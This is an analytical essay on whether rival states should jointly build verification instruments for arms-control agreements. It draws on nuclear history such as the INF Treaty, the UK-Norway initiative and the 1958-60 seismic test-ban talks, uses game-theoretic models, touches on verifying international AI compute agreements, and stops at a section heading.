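# Rival states building verification systems together: the case for and against

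## What verification between rivals has to achieve

Verification is how states that have signed an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. The agreement may limit missiles, ban a class of weapon or, in recent proposals, restrict how states train and use artificial intelligence. Much of the checking depends on equipment, such as a radiation detector beside a warhead container, a seal on a storeroom door or a device that records the traffic between AI chips. Each government has good reason to doubt equipment that its rival built, and one proposed remedy is for the two to design, test and build it together. Most of the practical experience comes from nuclear arms control, which is now at a low point. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has expired without a replacement.

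### Why an unchecked ban is not credible

*Verification in All Its Aspects* (United Nations, 2007) defines verification as a process in which states gather, combine and analyse information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. The panel of government experts that agreed on this definition included American, Russian and Chinese officials. The panel wanted verification to detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond, to deter states from attempting them, and to build confidence among states that comply. Caughley (2016) argues in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that an honest state might welcome checks because they let it show its innocence if a rival accuses it falsely.

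Verification usually starts with a declaration, a formal statement in which a state lists what it has, where, and of what type. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting a listed base and counting the missiles. Checking whether it is complete is harder, because they don't know where to look for anything the state left out. International nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites until 1991, when they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Work on AI makes the same distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking a state's declared uses of large computing clusters from searching for undeclared uses and hidden data centres.

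Without verification, each state has to trust its rival to pass up an advantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of the problem. One state is tempted to arm, and its rival may answer with an arms race or a war. In each round the first state can spend an amount k on a secret programme that succeeds with probability λ. If the programme does not succeed in that round, the rival still notices it with probability τ. Avoiding the conflict saves the two sides a total of S, and S is the most that the rival can offer in return for restraint. A deal without inspections can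 hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is the weight the states put on the next round compared with this one, W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it would get if the deal broke down. The left-hand side is the reward a cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the rival finds out, either by seeing the finished weapons or by catching the attempt. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose λ is 0.1. If the rival would notice one failed attempt in ten, the multiplier in square brackets is 0.19. If it would notice eight in ten, the multiplier is 0.82, and the deal can survive a temptation more than four times as large.

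### What a state can find out alone

A state can get some of that chance of detection by itself, with satellites, seismometers, intercepted signals and spies. Diplomats call the technical methods "national technical means". In 1972 American and Soviet negotiators relied only on these when they limited missile defences and agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Missile silos are large and immobile, so each side could count the other's by satellite.

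Cooperative means of verification require help from the state being checked, which has to admit inspectors, hand over data or let others install instruments. That state is the host, and the state doing the checking is the monitor. Papers on AI often use the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" instead. In most two-country treaties, each state is host and monitor in turn.

The limits of what each state could detect on its own shaped the first nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were discussing a ban on all tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so doubtful cases would have required a site visit. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Other differences also remained, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty the two governments signed later that year banned tests in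 the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but left underground testing legal.

Computing poses a similar difficulty. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider who finds one still does not know what its chips are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that national means are of limited use for checking compliance with rules on computation, and they look instead to cooperative checks on the chips.

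### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman attribute states' reluctance to prove compliance through open inspection to a transparency-security trade-off, in which what a state shows to prove compliance can also make it easier to attack or copy. Inspectors who tour a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how one might attack it. In the model, admitting inspectors raises τ, but it may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war. If it improves them enough, the monitor has a reason to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. In the worst case, no degree of openness is both revealing enough for the monitor and safe enough for the host.

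Their historical evidence covers arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. In their reading, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only capital ship construction, which each navy could monitor through espionage.

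Some earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because host states refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. The test-ban talks fit either account. Inspections did carry a risk of espionage, which fits Coe and Vaynman's view, but no seismologist had calculated that three visits were too few or that seven were enough, which fits the domestic explanation.

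Better sensors do not necessarily ease the problem, because a state can use the same information to monitor an agreement and to gain a military advantage, as Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Daley works through what this could mean for AI. A monitor checking whether a training run had stayed below an agreed size might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training workload. It could also use the answers to work out how quickly the host can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. The host also has to worry that the monitor could keep the data and analyse them again later with better software.

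### One instrument, two worries

The same conflict appears on a small scale whenever the two states have to rely on one instrument. Suppose that a treaty obliges the host to dismantle some of its warheads. The host brings out a sealed container and declares that there is a warhead inside. If the container held ordinary nuclear waste, both parties could stand at a radiation detector and read the same screen. A detailed reading from a warhead would give away part of its design, so the instrument has to measure everything and display only an agreed answer, such as a light that turns green when the amount of plutonium exceeds a threshold. (Engineers call the hardware, software and procedures that keep the rest in an information barrier.)

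The monitor now has to decide whether to believe a green light, since a hidden switch could turn it green for any container. The host fears that the instrument stores the full reading or transmits it to someone outside.

The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (US National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017) uses separate terms for the two worries. Certification is how the host satisfies itself that equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not leak secrets. Authentication is how the monitor satisfies itself that nobody has altered or replaced the equipment and that it reports the true state of the item. In *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015), authentication also includes assurance that the data came from the right device within the right period and that nobody changed them afterwards. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification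 Systems* (Brotz, 2019) reduces both processes to one test of whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

Either party could run that test if it had the instrument to itself for long enough. But if the monitor examines the instrument on Monday and the host on Tuesday, by Wednesday the monitor cannot be sure that the host did not tamper with it. If they swap days, the host has the same doubt about the monitor. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, therefore expect both parties to insist on the last private inspection, which only one can have.

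The host starts with an advantage, because the instrument sits in its building and its own guards control the door. It also demands total confidence that no secret will escape, while the monitor usually asks only for "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues think two things correct this imbalance. The host will be the monitor on the next visit, and either party can veto a design it dislikes. Taking turns matters less in a treaty among many states, because some, as Brotz suggests, may inspect others without ever being hosts.

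Friendly states run into the same conflict between certifying and authenticating equipment. In 2011 the United States and Britain, playing two fictitious countries, rehearsed the dismantlement of a mock weapon containing real fissile material at a working British nuclear site. They already had a legal agreement to exchange nuclear secrets, and a leak would have done little harm. Even so, the NNSA report lists this conflict among the results of the exercise.

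### Standards, tools and institutions

States that cooperate on verification can share a standard, a tool or an institution, and they need not share all of them.

A standard defines what counts as evidence and how much is enough. In the container example, the parties might agree that a radiation signal above a threshold shows that fissile material is present. They could not sensibly treat the lack of a signal as proof of its absence, since shielding can block the signal. They also have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. According to the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Caughley quotes, most people accept that some violations will go undetected as long as they are too small to matter, while others will tolerate none. The tolerable amount can change as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues observe that a ten per cent error matters far less among 4,000 warheads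 than among 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could be decisive once every other state had given up its own.

A tool is an instrument or code, and an institution is the body that operates the tools, keeps the records and hears complaints. The institution may be an international agency, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, or a commission made up only of the two parties. In either case, the United Nations panel left the final judgement on compliance to the states.

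The 1972 agreements show that rivals can set up a joint forum for questions about compliance without sharing instruments. Each side watched the other with its own satellites. Such a forum helps only if the parties use it. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the 2019 end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in good part to Washington and Moscow's failure to work through their accusations in the commission they had created for this.

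### Ways to obtain a tool

States that need an instrument for use on a host's territory can obtain it in several ways.

- Supplied by the monitor. The monitor designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. Most IAEA inspections work like this.
- Supplied by the host. The host designs, builds and certifies, and the monitor then gets a chance to authenticate, often under tight restrictions. MacArthur and colleagues give as an example the FMTTD, an American demonstration system for measuring fissile material.
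- Bought from a third party, usually as a commercial product. Brotz warns that the maker's name settles little, and he counts the equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. A detector that the host bought in a shop and kept in a cupboard until the inspectors arrived is the host's detector.
- Parallel development. Each state builds its own tools and the two compare results or methods. In 2001 American and British specialists applied their own techniques to warheads and components at a British site.
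- Open development. The designers publish the design so that anyone, including states with no part in the agreement, can look for flaws. Brotz cites work from 2016 by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser towards an open-hardware computer for checking warheads.
- Joint development. Both states design the tool together and share in making and testing it. In the version that MacArthur and colleagues describe, each state also receives an identical reference copy of the finished system, and neither may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand. The United States and Britain chose this route for a portal monitor, a radiation detector for arms-control use.

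These routes can overlap. Two states that develop a tool jointly may also publish the design. The host and the monitor can each supply some of the components and assemble the equipment together just before an inspection. This joint assembly does not amount to joint development if neither state had a say in how the other designed its parts.

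## Deciding whether to build together

Joint development is slow, and it puts each government's specialists in regular contact with the other's. Two rivals will choose it only if easier ways of getting a verification tool have failed or look likely to fail. The usual argument for it is that neither state will rely on equipment it did not help make, and the usual objection is that a state that helped make a detector knows how to get past it.

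### The case for a shared tool

Even unfounded suspicion of a rival's tool does harm, because a host that has kept the agreement gets no credit when the tool shows a green light. Either state can also veto a tool it distrusts. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors needed a neutron detector to help distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. American engineers built the detector, but the Soviet government had to approve it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, negotiators were still arguing over specifications when the two governments signed the treaty. The engineers finished the detector only afterwards.

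The episode also suggests that rivals can sometimes do without joint development. The detector had a simple task, and the monitor had no reason to think it was rigged because the monitor had built it. The Soviet side only had to check that it was safe and leaked no secrets. An instrument with an information barrier is harder to approve without having helped build it, because the monitor cannot check its results against the data.

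Partners who design such an instrument together can deal with hidden parts before anyone builds them. In 2007 Britain and Norway began work on a device that checks whether a plutonium sample contains more than an agreed fraction of plutonium-239, the isotope weapon-makers want. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, recommends that partners agree on a thorough specification covering data collection, analysis, and all hardware and software. An unexplained component then stands out as a departure from the specification. If the monitor first finds such a component in a finished instrument, the two sides will probably argue about it during an inspection.

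Designers also learn from early contact where the tool will have to work. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played inspectors on a first visit to a warhead storage site. Their British hosts would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge how well seals or a radiation detector would work on the containers, or how the hosts might fool a measurement, and they left without an inspection strategy.

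A joint project also trains specialists in each country who know how the instrument works and can advise their own government on whether to trust it. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share technical beliefs and have some influence on policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits one such American community with a key role in creating the international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, cautions that these groups vary in influence, partly because of their internal dynamics. Even if engineers from both states agree, they will not change a government's verdict if no minister consults them. They may also grow attached to the project, so a government would be wise to also consult specialists who had no part in it.

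### Objections and replies

Someone who has helped design a radiation detector knows roughly how much shielding would push a signal below its threshold, which is useful to a state that wants to cheat. But the host will insist on examining any instrument before it comes near a warhead, no matter who built it, and would learn much of this anyway. The monitor can still keep secret when it will use the instrument, on which items, and which of several identical units it will pick. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among good practices for verifying AI agreements. These precautions do not protect a method that works only as long as the host does not understand it, so a state that has such a method should keep it out of the joint project.

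A shared design may also contain a mistake that blinds both states at once. Neither has to give up its satellites or its spies, however, and evidence from them may reveal what the shared instrument has missed. A tool built by one side can contain the same mistake, with fewer people looking for it. Joint development becomes dangerous here if the partners let their separate means of detection run down because they have a shared one. (Finding a flaw that every copy has in common is a problem of its own, since comparing the copies will not reveal it.)

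Engineers who work together for years will learn things about each other's programmes. A treaty barred Britain from helping Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, to acquire them. Norway and the United Kingdom report that they never discussed or used information that could help a state to build a weapon. They tested the device on plutonium samples, some of them internationally recognised standards, and never needed a warhead. So partners can do a good deal of design work on materials that are not secret. The case offers rivals little reassurance beyond that. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* lists a "mutual will to succeed" among the assumptions of the exercises, and says that trust and a good relationship got the partners through their early difficulties.

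A state might also join to stall. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) complained that arms-control talks had delayed American weapons such as the MX missile and the B-1 bomber, while Moscow gained from breaking the agreements it had already signed. His complaint applies when one side holds back its own programmes during talks, which a technical project need not require. If both states continue as before until they have a working tool and a signed agreement, a state that stalls gains little beyond wasting some of the other side's engineering time. The partners can also set a deadline for each stage and agree that either may leave with its copy of the work if one is missed.

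Dewey also worried that a weak check might give intelligence agencies false confidence, whereas they would at least stay alert if a treaty known to be difficult to verify were left unsigned. The SALT II agreement of 1979 provided for visible external features on bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that satellites could tell them from other bombers, and Dewey pointed out that a state could use such features to mislead. He also doubted the value of inspecting known missile factories when the Soviet Union had so much room to hide others. The partners can reduce the risk of false confidence by testing the tool against deliberate attempts to fool it and publishing the error rates alongside a list of what it cannot detect. Governments have accepted known gaps before. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials judged the INF inspections good enough even though they expected them to miss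 some violations.

Some critics would reject joint building before considering any of these questions. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman also assume opposed aims but find that a deal can hold if monitoring is good enough and safe enough, because racing and fighting leave everyone worse off. Their argument requires both governments to want a deal on some terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts that condition ahead of any question of enforcement and judges that rivals do not currently meet it.

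A lack of political will today is a weaker argument against research than against a treaty. After decades of Soviet refusals, American agencies believed that extensive on-site inspection would never happen, and they had funded little research on it outside government. Then Moscow accepted inspections in 1986 and again in 1987. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, had three months to build a full-scale demonstration of a system for monitoring a factory's perimeter and gates. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that earlier research might have helped the negotiators and left the laboratories better prepared. But it was recommending a national programme, which a government can run without a foreign partner.

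### A worked game

Joint development may make a tool easier to trust but also easier to evade. A small game with illustrative numbers shows the trade-off. Each state gets 3 if both comply with an agreement and 1 if both race. A state that cheats unnoticed gets 5 and its victim gets −5. If the tool catches the cheating, both states go back to racing and each gets 1.

Let d be the probability that an honest tool detects cheating. A host that cheats can then expect

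d × 1 + (1 − d) × 5 = 5 − 4d

Complying pays 3, so the host has no reason to cheat if d is at least 0.5.

The monitor has a separate decision to make. Let r be the probability, in its judgement, that the host has rigged the tool, and assume that a host which has done so will cheat and get away with it. If an honest tool is good enough to deter cheating, the monitor can expect from joining

(1 − r) × 3 + r × (−5) = 3 − 8r

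It can have 1 by staying out and racing, so it joins only if r is at most 0.25.

| Tool | d | r | Host's payoff from cheating | Monitor's payoff from joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the host | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | The monitor stays out |
| Built jointly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | The agreement holds |
| Built jointly, with workings that help evasion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.4 | −2.8 | The host would cheat, so the monitor stays out |

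The host's tool is the best detector in the table, but it is useless because the monitor does not trust it. The successful joint tool detects slightly less, and the monitor suspects rigging much less. However, if the host learns enough from the project to lower d to 0.4, it would cheat even against an unrigged tool, and the monitor's low suspicion would no longer help.

Higher stakes make both conditions stricter. If undetected cheating gained a state 9 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.75, and the successful joint tool would fall short of that. If the victim stood to lose 13 instead of 5, the monitor would join only if r were at most 0.125. A tool good enough for a minor agreement may therefore be too weak for one that covers a decisive military advantage.

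In the game, the victim always responds once it catches a cheat. Dewey doubted that states behave this way, because he thought the American debate over Soviet violations had shown that detection does not bring a swift and firm response. Better detection tools cannot fully make up for a government's hesitation. If the victim responds only eight times in ten, a tool with a d of 0.6 deters no better than one with a d of 0.48 would if the victim always responded, and cheating is worthwhile again.

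Leaks would add another condition. If inspections reveal secrets worth x to a state, the state gains from the agreement only when 3 − x is more than 1. A tool built by the monitor may therefore fail even if the monitor trusts it completely. In the terms of the game, Trachtenberg's objection is that a state that expects to win the race values racing at more than 3, so it will not join whatever the tool can do.

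### What taking part reveals about intentions

The monitor's suspicion depends on both the instrument and what sort of state the monitor thinks it is dealing with. Agreeing to a joint project might change that belief. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. He found that trustworthy states can do this if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

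Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a two-round version of Kydd's model. In each round, both states choose whether to cooperate. A benign state gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it exploits a cooperative partner. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets −1 if its partner exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. The first round's payoffs are all multiplied by α, so its stakes can be smaller or larger than the second's. Each state believes the other is benign with probability t.

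Suppose a hostile state cooperates in the first round to look benign. This costs it α whatever the partner does. In return it has a chance t of meeting a benign partner that it can exploit in the second round, for a payoff of 2. Imitation is therefore not worth the price if α is at least 2t. A benign state that cooperates first gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if its partner is hostile, and it also has a chance t of mutual cooperation later, again worth 2. When t is below one half, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not if

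2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 0.40 and 0.67 times as much as the second. At 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.25. In theory a suitable first step always exists, but for two states with little trust it has to be small, and they have little room for error in choosing it.

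Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Middling stakes worked best, as Kydd's model predicts, but the effect was much weaker than predicted. Players remained unsure even after the most credible signals, pairs of benign players often ended up competing, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Laboratory players are a rough stand-in for governments, but the result is a reason not to expect a first project to transform relations between rivals.

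Joining a joint verification project can signal that a state intends to comply only if joining is a greater burden for a state that plans to cheat than for an honest one. Attending a workshop is easy for both. Letting foreign engineers test a prototype at a working site is a nuisance for an honest host but a serious risk for one that is hiding violations. However, a cheat may also be keen to join so that it can study the detector. The partners could make the signal more informative by scheduling access to working sites early in the project and detailed work on the detector's weak points later.

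Inducements also make cooperation weaker evidence of good intentions. The model in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* shows that when a state reliably rewards cooperation, hostile states also have a strong incentive to cooperate. A government that offers trade concessions in exchange for a joint laboratory may get the laboratory but learn little about its partner's intentions.

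### Whether verification replaces trust

Coe and Vaynman argue that with sufficient monitoring there is "no need for trust", because each state will see cheating at once and respond. The Obama administration defended its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in similar terms. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, disagree and argue that trust has to come before verification. Intrusive inspection makes a state vulnerable, so in their view leaders accept it only when they already expect the other side not to exploit them.

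The INF Treaty is a test case for both views. The Soviet Union walked out of arms-control talks after American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, and returned in March 1985. That November, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. Two years later they signed the treaty, under which each country's inspectors lived on the other's territory. Wheeler and colleagues regard Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan as necessary for the treaty, but not sufficient.

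Coe and Vaynman attribute the same treaty to changes in the inspections. American officials first asked for access "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept it at their own sites. They replaced it with a plan that opened one production plant on each side. They also designed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence.

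The two accounts are compatible. Trust may explain why Gorbachev was willing to question his generals, and the narrower inspections explain how an American government that still expected cheating could sign. Both changes came in the same few years, so this one treaty cannot show whether either change alone would have been enough.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about what the other state intends, while confidence is a judgement, based on evidence, about one's own ability to notice if it does something else. Two states can have very little trust and a great deal of confidence. A joint project needs at least enough trust at the start for each side to believe that the other's government will let its engineers finish the work. The resulting instrument should give a result that the monitor can believe without trusting the host. Norway and the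 United Kingdom warn that people who know each other well may mistake their trust in the other party for confidence in the process. A monitor whose engineers have spent five years with the host's engineers is at risk of making this mistake.

Working side by side does not always build trust. Hauck and Russell's (2016) *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* describes a rehearsal that the United States and Britain held in 2010 and 2011. The two teams had negotiated which equipment to use, but the monitors saw authentication as their own business, while the hosts expected an equal stake in it because a botched check could wrongly suggest that they had broken the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and their refusals to answer made the hosts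 doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate. This happened between close allies, so rivals would need to write down who may do what, and who has to explain it, before they build the first prototype.

Formal rules can also crowd out goodwill. *Trust, Reciprocity and Rules* (Rietz, Schniter and colleagues, 2011) studied a laboratory game in which players invest money with others who decide how much to return. When a rule set a minimum return, voluntary returns almost disappeared, and the mildest rule did the most damage. An arms-control treaty depends less on voluntary generosity than that game does, so the finding probably matters more for the working relationship between the engineers than for compliance.

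States will probably still need some trust in each other. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) expect that secrecy will make complete confidence in a dismantlement very difficult or impossible. They used simulated inspections to study how people behave when information is missing. A government can also refuse to be reassured by any evidence. Wheeler and colleagues recount that in the early 1980s some American officials saw even Soviet compliance as a cover for cheating. Joint development cannot lower r in a government that reasons this way.

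### Joint, parallel or open

Parallel development avoids the main danger of joint work, because neither state teaches the other the weak points of its tool. The monitor also has no reason to suspect that its own tool is rigged. If two separately built tools each have a d of only 0.4 and their weak points are unrelated, a cheat evades both with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The pair therefore catches it with a probability of 0.64, which is enough in the worked game. If both tools have the same weak points, that probability stays at 0.4. Two tools also raise more false alarms. If each raises a false alarm in five per cent of honest inspections, and either alarm counts, nearly ten per cent of honest inspections will end in an accusation.

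The host will refuse to let the monitor bring a tool into a building that holds warheads if the tool's workings are secret, but revealing them gives up much of the advantage of working alone. Parallel development is therefore the better choice where the instruments can stay away from secrets, as with seismometers outside the host's territory or measurements of test objects that both states agree are harmless. It also suits states whose relations are too poor for their engineers to meet. The two states still need to agree in advance what to do if their tools give different results.

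Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, propose openly developing a secure processor that would monitor information entering and leaving an AI chip and block computations that break agreed rules. They want the design to be fully open-source so that each party can check that the mechanism works as its makers claim, without relying on the other for information. Norway and the United Kingdom think the wider world is likely to have more confidence in a process that many states helped develop than in one developed by only two.

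Publishing a design gives would-be cheats everywhere the same information that joint development gives to one partner, so a method that fails once people understand it is unsuitable for publication. A published design also does not show whether the chip in a particular data centre matches it. Open development is the better choice when many states must believe the result, when nothing in the design is classified, and when security depends on things the parties can keep secret after publication, such as cryptographic keys or the monitor's random choice of units.

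States might instead ask a neutral third party to build the tool and run the checks. Coe and Vaynman point out that both states must then trust the third party. One may doubt that it will report cheating, and the other may fear that its rival has placed spies inside it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

Joint development makes most sense where an instrument must work on the host's territory and close to its secrets, where either state would veto a tool it could not fully examine, and where knowing the design would do little to help either state cheat. Both governments must also be willing to let their specialists meet for several years. If they are unsure of that, they can write the specification together and build their instruments separately, so that each still has a working tool if the partnership breaks down.

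## Agreeing on a method and testing it on both sides' territory

Before two states build an instrument together, they need to agree on what it should measure and how to read the result. American and Soviet scientists worked on these questions for three decades for underground nuclear tests. They tried a conference of experts, a standing international group and a private project between scientists, and in 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

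A seismometer can record an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The monitor has to pick out the signal from the background noise and rule out an earthquake. If a treaty limits the size of tests, the monitor also has to estimate the yield, which is the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.)

### The Geneva network of 1958

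In the late 1950s the United States wanted a working control system before it would agree to stop nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations, and called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would automatically follow, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban. The Americans meant that the scientists should find out whether a treaty was feasible.

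The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries. They had data from only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier that the United States had set off in Nevada the year before. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, but in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Western delegates did not want to rely on stations run by the host, because the host could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

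The delegations had very different networks in mind.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, 10 on ships | Identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

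Both sides accepted the British compromise, in which each land post would have an array of about ten seismometers. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unidentified at the five-kiloton level and might need an on-site inspection. The experts did not settle who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

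New data soon undermined the agreed figures. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, and in January its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would reach the agreed 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. The first movement of the ground was harder to read than the experts had assumed. American seismologists also concluded that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. If explosions of a given yield produced weaker signals than they had thought, many more earthquakes would resemble them. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, assured officials in Washington that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But Soviet scientists had taken no part in the measurements,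 and their government refused for months to consider the data.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then theorized that a country could hide a nuclear test by a method known as decoupling. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls would stay so low that the rock would spring back, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb could then pass for one of about a kiloton. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money working out how to break it. Someone had to test the network against deliberate evasion, and the 1958 conference had not done so. But the Americans did this work alone and presented it after both sides had accepted the network, so it looked like a way of backing out.

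The scientists met again in November 1959. Their verbatim records are the basis of the account by Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Soviet delegation objected that the Americans had not used the type of seismograph specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met that specification, including any Soviet one. The Soviet side also wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using all the data. The two delegations ended up with different formulas for the magnitude M produced by a yield of Y kilotons:

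American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this gap greatly changed how many earthquakes the network would have to distinguish from explosions. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet delegation's final report put it at 3,000.

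Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter, who opposed it, both defended the decoupling theory. Barth found no sign in the records that either delegation disbelieved its own arguments. The data were ambiguous enough for honest people to read them in the way that suited their government. The two sides could have left less room for this by agreeing, before the next explosion, on which instruments, stations and magnitude scale would count and how a new result would change the threshold.

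Both delegations were wrong about something. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. The Soviet scientists were wrong about decoupling, which one of them had said would barely affect the signal. In the *Executive Summary* of *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a fully decoupled explosion might produce a signal 70 times smaller at low frequencies, but only 7 to 10 times smaller at high ones. It considered decoupling a possible way to hide tests of a few kilotons, but not credible above ten kilotons.

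The two governments came close to adopting a standard that would have treated them very unequally. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. In March the Soviet Union accepted that figure and a joint research programme, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later proved to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, which had not yet been used for underground explosions. The same limit would therefore have allowed the United States tests four times as large as those allowed at the Soviet site. The talks collapsed before the limit was adopted.

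The dispute did produce a great deal of research. American support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and in the early 1960s the Department of Defense raised government funding more than thirtyfold. The department paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests well enough to meet Washington's 1963 demands, although nobody ever built the Geneva network. In 1990 the US Department of Energy still spent about $75 million on monitoring nuclear tests, out of roughly $130 million for verification technology, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

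### The Group of Scientific Experts

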